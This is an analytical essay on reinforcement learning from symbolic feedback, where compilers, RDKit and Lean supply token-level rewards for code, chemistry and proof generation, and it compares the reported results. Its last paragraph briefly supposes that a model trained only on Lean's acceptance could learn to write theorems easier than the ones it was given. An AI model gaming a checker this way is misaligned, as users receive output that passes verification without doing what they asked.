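In *Neuro-Symbolic Techniques for LLM-based Code Generation, Translation and Auto-Formalization*, a talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference, Jana and Ganesh (2025) object that the reward model is a black box with no guarantee of being right. It also usually gives one number for the whole answer, and large sets of good human comparisons are hard to collect. For C++ code, a reward model might score a program that looks tidy higher than one that compiles. A compiler applies the language's rules directly, needs no human ratings, and reports the line where it found a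 problem.

### From a certificate to token rewards

In each round of RLSF, the model answers a prompt and a reasoner checks the answer. The reasoner returns a certificate, such as a proof or a compiler's list of errors, that records what is right or wrong with the answer. A fixed rule converts the certificate into a reward for each token, and reinforcement learning makes tokens with high rewards more likely. As in CoTran, the reasoner does not have to supply gradients.

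Jha and colleagues require "poly-sized" certificates, whose length grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Standard SAT solvers cannot always provide one, because some formulas without a solution have only exponentially long proofs in the proof system these solvers use. By contrast, a list of faulty lines is never longer than the program.

The method also requires the model's output to be in a formal language that a reasoner can process. The reasoner must be able to give feedback on separate segments of that output, so a solver that returns only "no" is not sufficient.

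For C++, the reasoner is the compiler g++ together with a set of tests. If g++ reports an error in one line of a five-line program, the tokens in that line get a reward of 0 and those in the other four lines get 1. If the program compiles, every token gets 1 plus the fraction of tests passed, so passing 6 of 10 tests gives each token 1.6.

The compiler does not always report the line that needs fixing. Suppose line 3 declares a variable called "totl" by mistake, and line 4 prints "total". The compiler reports line 4 because it contains a name that the program never declared. RLSF then gives a reward of 0 to the tokens in line 4, which are as the programmer intended, and 1 to the misspelling in line 3. The feedback correctly marks where the program breaks the language's rules, but not the mistake that caused the error. Training over many samples may still correct for this, since programs with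 matching names receive a higher total reward.

The tests also do not identify faulty lines. Once a program compiles, all its tokens receive the same reward, as in CoTran, and this reward reflects whether the program computes the right result. RLSF therefore gives token-level feedback only on compilation errors.

### The code experiment

The code task is to translate pseudo-code, a description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned several small models, including Google's CodeGemma-2b. After supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce reference programs, 9.87% of CodeGemma's programs were functionally correct. With a yes-or-no reward, the figure was 24.71%, and with RLSF it was 41.30%.

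The last step, from the yes-or-no reward to RLSF, gains 16.59 points but changes two things at once. RLSF marks individual lines and also uses the test results, whereas the yes-or-no reward depends only on whether the program compiles. A model trained with the yes-or-no reward has no incentive to prefer a correct program to a wrong one that compiles, so the tests are a more obvious explanation for a gain in functional correctness than the detailed feedback. A fairer comparison would give every token 0 if the program does not compile, and 1 plus the share of tests passed if it does. Any remaining difference from RLSF would then come from marking individual lines.

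Jana and Ganesh also compare the trained CodeGemma with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they describe as 100 times larger. CodeGemma was ahead by 34.82 points in compilation and 17.01 points in functional correctness. GPT-3.5 therefore scored about 24.3% in functional correctness, roughly the same as CodeGemma after training with yes-or-no rewards. This is better evidence for the value of feedback than CoTran's comparison with ChatGPT, in which the small model was already ahead after ordinary training. CodeGemma was still far behind GPT-3.5 after supervised training and caught up only after training with a compiler's feedback.

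However, CodeGemma was the only one of the small models to beat GPT-3.5 on all three measures of code quality. The GPT models received no fine-tuning for the task, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would do with the same training.

### Chemistry and the Game of 24

In the chemistry tasks, Meta's Galactica-1.3b writes molecules as strings of characters. It must generate a molecule that fits a description, predict the product of a reaction, or work backwards from a product to the reactants (retrosynthesis). The reasoner is RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit. When the model generates a molecule from a description, tokens with syntax errors earn 0 and the others earn 1. If the molecule lacks a functional group in the description, such as the oxygen-hydrogen pair that makes a compound an alcohol, RLSF penalizes the entire string. The token that marks the end of the answer earns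 1 only if the whole answer is correct.

In this task, Jana and Ganesh report that RLSF raised the share of valid molecules by 58 points over supervised training, but raised the share that exactly matched the reference by only 8. The larger gain is in validity, which RDKit rewards directly. A valid molecule can contain the right groups and still be the wrong answer. In SMILES, a common notation for molecules, "CCO" is ethanol, an alcohol with two carbon atoms. If the description asks for an alcohol with three, "CCO" is wrong even though its syntax is correct and it contains the required group.

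Exact matches rose more in the other two tasks, by 19.4 points for predicting products and 33.7 for retrosynthesis. In these tasks, the reasoner checks syntax and what Jana and Ganesh call the first law of chemistry, presumably that reactions neither create nor destroy atoms. A known reactant or product also narrows the answer more than a verbal description does, which may help explain the larger gains.

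Jana and Ganesh report that the trained Galactica outperformed GPT-4, which they estimate is about 1,000 times its size, on all three tasks. Meta had built Galactica for scientific text, which gave it an advantage before RLSF began, and it was then trained on the tasks themselves.

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. One solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). A computer algebra system checks the model's solution and supplies the feedback for its tokens. The success rate of Meta's Llama2-7b rose from 1% to 26%, which is 7 points above GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4's 69%. The project page for the ECAI version lists this game among the tasks in which RLSF lets smaller models "significantly outperform much larger closed-source models", though Llama2-7b outperformed only GPT-3.5.

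Jha and colleagues train a model on a task and test it on new examples of the same kind, so a better score on the Game of 24 is little evidence of how Llama2 would handle other mathematics. They do not claim that RLSF improves a model's reasoning in general.

### Detailed feedback and a single verdict

Developers now commonly train language models on mathematics and code with rewards that a program can check, a practice usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Qwen Team's coding agent, for example, learned from test results. There is no good evidence that the practice came from Ganesh's group. PPOCoder, a competitor of CoTran, had already rewarded a model based on compiler feedback. In their 2025 talk, Jana and Ganesh presented AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 as examples of other researchers combining language models with formal verification. In *ProofBridge*,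 Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) cite CoTran when mentioning the compilation-based rewards used to train another prover, Kimina-Prover, but this self-citation does not show that Kimina-Prover's developers took the idea from CoTran.

RLSF uses a more detailed reward than most of this training. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, note that training on verifiable rewards has typically relied on a single yes-or-no signal. They liken their overall reward for a proof to the one in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. Jana and Ganesh criticize DeepSeek-Prover's yes-or-no feedback as too sparse.

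More detailed feedback can help a model learn from failed attempts. Suppose a model fails all eight of its attempts at a hard theorem. A yes-or-no reward gives each attempt 0, so a method that learns by comparing the attempts' rewards learns nothing. Feedback on individual steps can still distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that went wrong at the start.

Kim and Yun, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, each of which reduces what remains to be proved. If the third of five tactics fails, Kim and Yun's method scores the first two −0.05 each and the last three −0.1 each. The fourth and fifth count as errors even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step. In a successful proof, every tactic scores 1.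 The method then subtracts the model's average success rate on that theorem from each tactic's score and combines the result with the overall reward for the proof.

They used 10,000 examples to train two 7-billion-parameter models that already specialized in proofs. The table shows the share of theorems for which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. MiniF2F contains competition-level problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

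| Model and benchmark | Before this training | Yes-or-no reward | Yes-or-no reward plus tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

Unlike the C++ experiment, this comparison isolates the effect of more detailed feedback, since both rewards come from the same Lean check of the same kind of proof. The tactic scores added at most 1.3 points, and nothing for STP-Lean on ProofNet. Without the verdict on the whole proof, they brought STP-Lean to only 56.8% on miniF2F, almost exactly its starting score.

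Which tokens received the reward also mattered. Kim and Yun got their best result by attaching each tactic's score to its first token, which names the kind of step the model has chosen. When they attached it to every token of the tactic, much as RLSF marks every token of a line, STP-Lean scored 57.8% on miniF2F with 64 attempts, no better than with the yes-or-no reward.

The gap between these small gains and RLSF's 16.59 points supports the suspicion that much of RLSF's advantage came from the tests. Lean's yes-or-no reward already measures success because it covers the entire proof, while the one in the C++ experiment measures only compilation. But the evidence is indirect. CodeGemma started from a much lower level than the two provers, and detailed feedback may help more when a model seldom succeeds.

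### What "sound" feedback covers

Jha and colleagues describe the reasoners in RLSF as sound. A sound system proves only what follows from its rules and assumptions, and a sound checker never accepts an invalid proof. This guarantee covers only the property checked, which may be a small part of what the user wants. For example, a proof that a program never crashes with a memory error doesn't show that it computes the right answer. In the C++ task, the compiler checks only the language's rules, and the tests check only particular inputs.

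The group's later work with Lean shows how wide this gap can be. *ProofBridge* translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Unlike RLSF, it uses Lean's errors to repair an answer while the model is in use. It first retrieves five related Lean proofs as examples for a fine-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, which writes a translation. Lean then checks the proof, and a language model judges whether the translated theorem means the same as the original. If either check fails, the fine-tuned model tries to repair its answer, up to five times.

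Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one the mathematician intended. A system asked to translate "there are infinitely many primes" could write "there is a prime greater than 5" and prove it, and Lean would accept the proof.

To measure such mismatches, Jana and colleagues compared each accepted theorem with a trusted Lean version of the original. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had up to five tries to prove the two equivalent, and Lean checked the proof. With 32 attempts per problem, *ProofBridge* produced a theorem and proof that Lean accepted for 95.49% of 244 problems, but a theorem shown to match the original for only 62.70%. Some of the rest may also match, because Gemini could use only certain proof steps and may have missed a valid proof.

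The repair loop accounts for part of both results, which were 89.75% and 55.33% without it. Lean's error messages can therefore help a model without further training, although the loop also relies on the language model's judgement of meaning, which is not guaranteed to be correct.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Jana and colleagues gave the original Kimina-Prover model five randomly chosen examples, the share of problems with an answer that Lean accepted rose from 75.00% to 93.85%, but the share with a theorem shown to match the original fell from 40.16% to 31.56%. A model trained only on Lean's acceptance could learn to write theorems that are easier to prove than the ones it was given.
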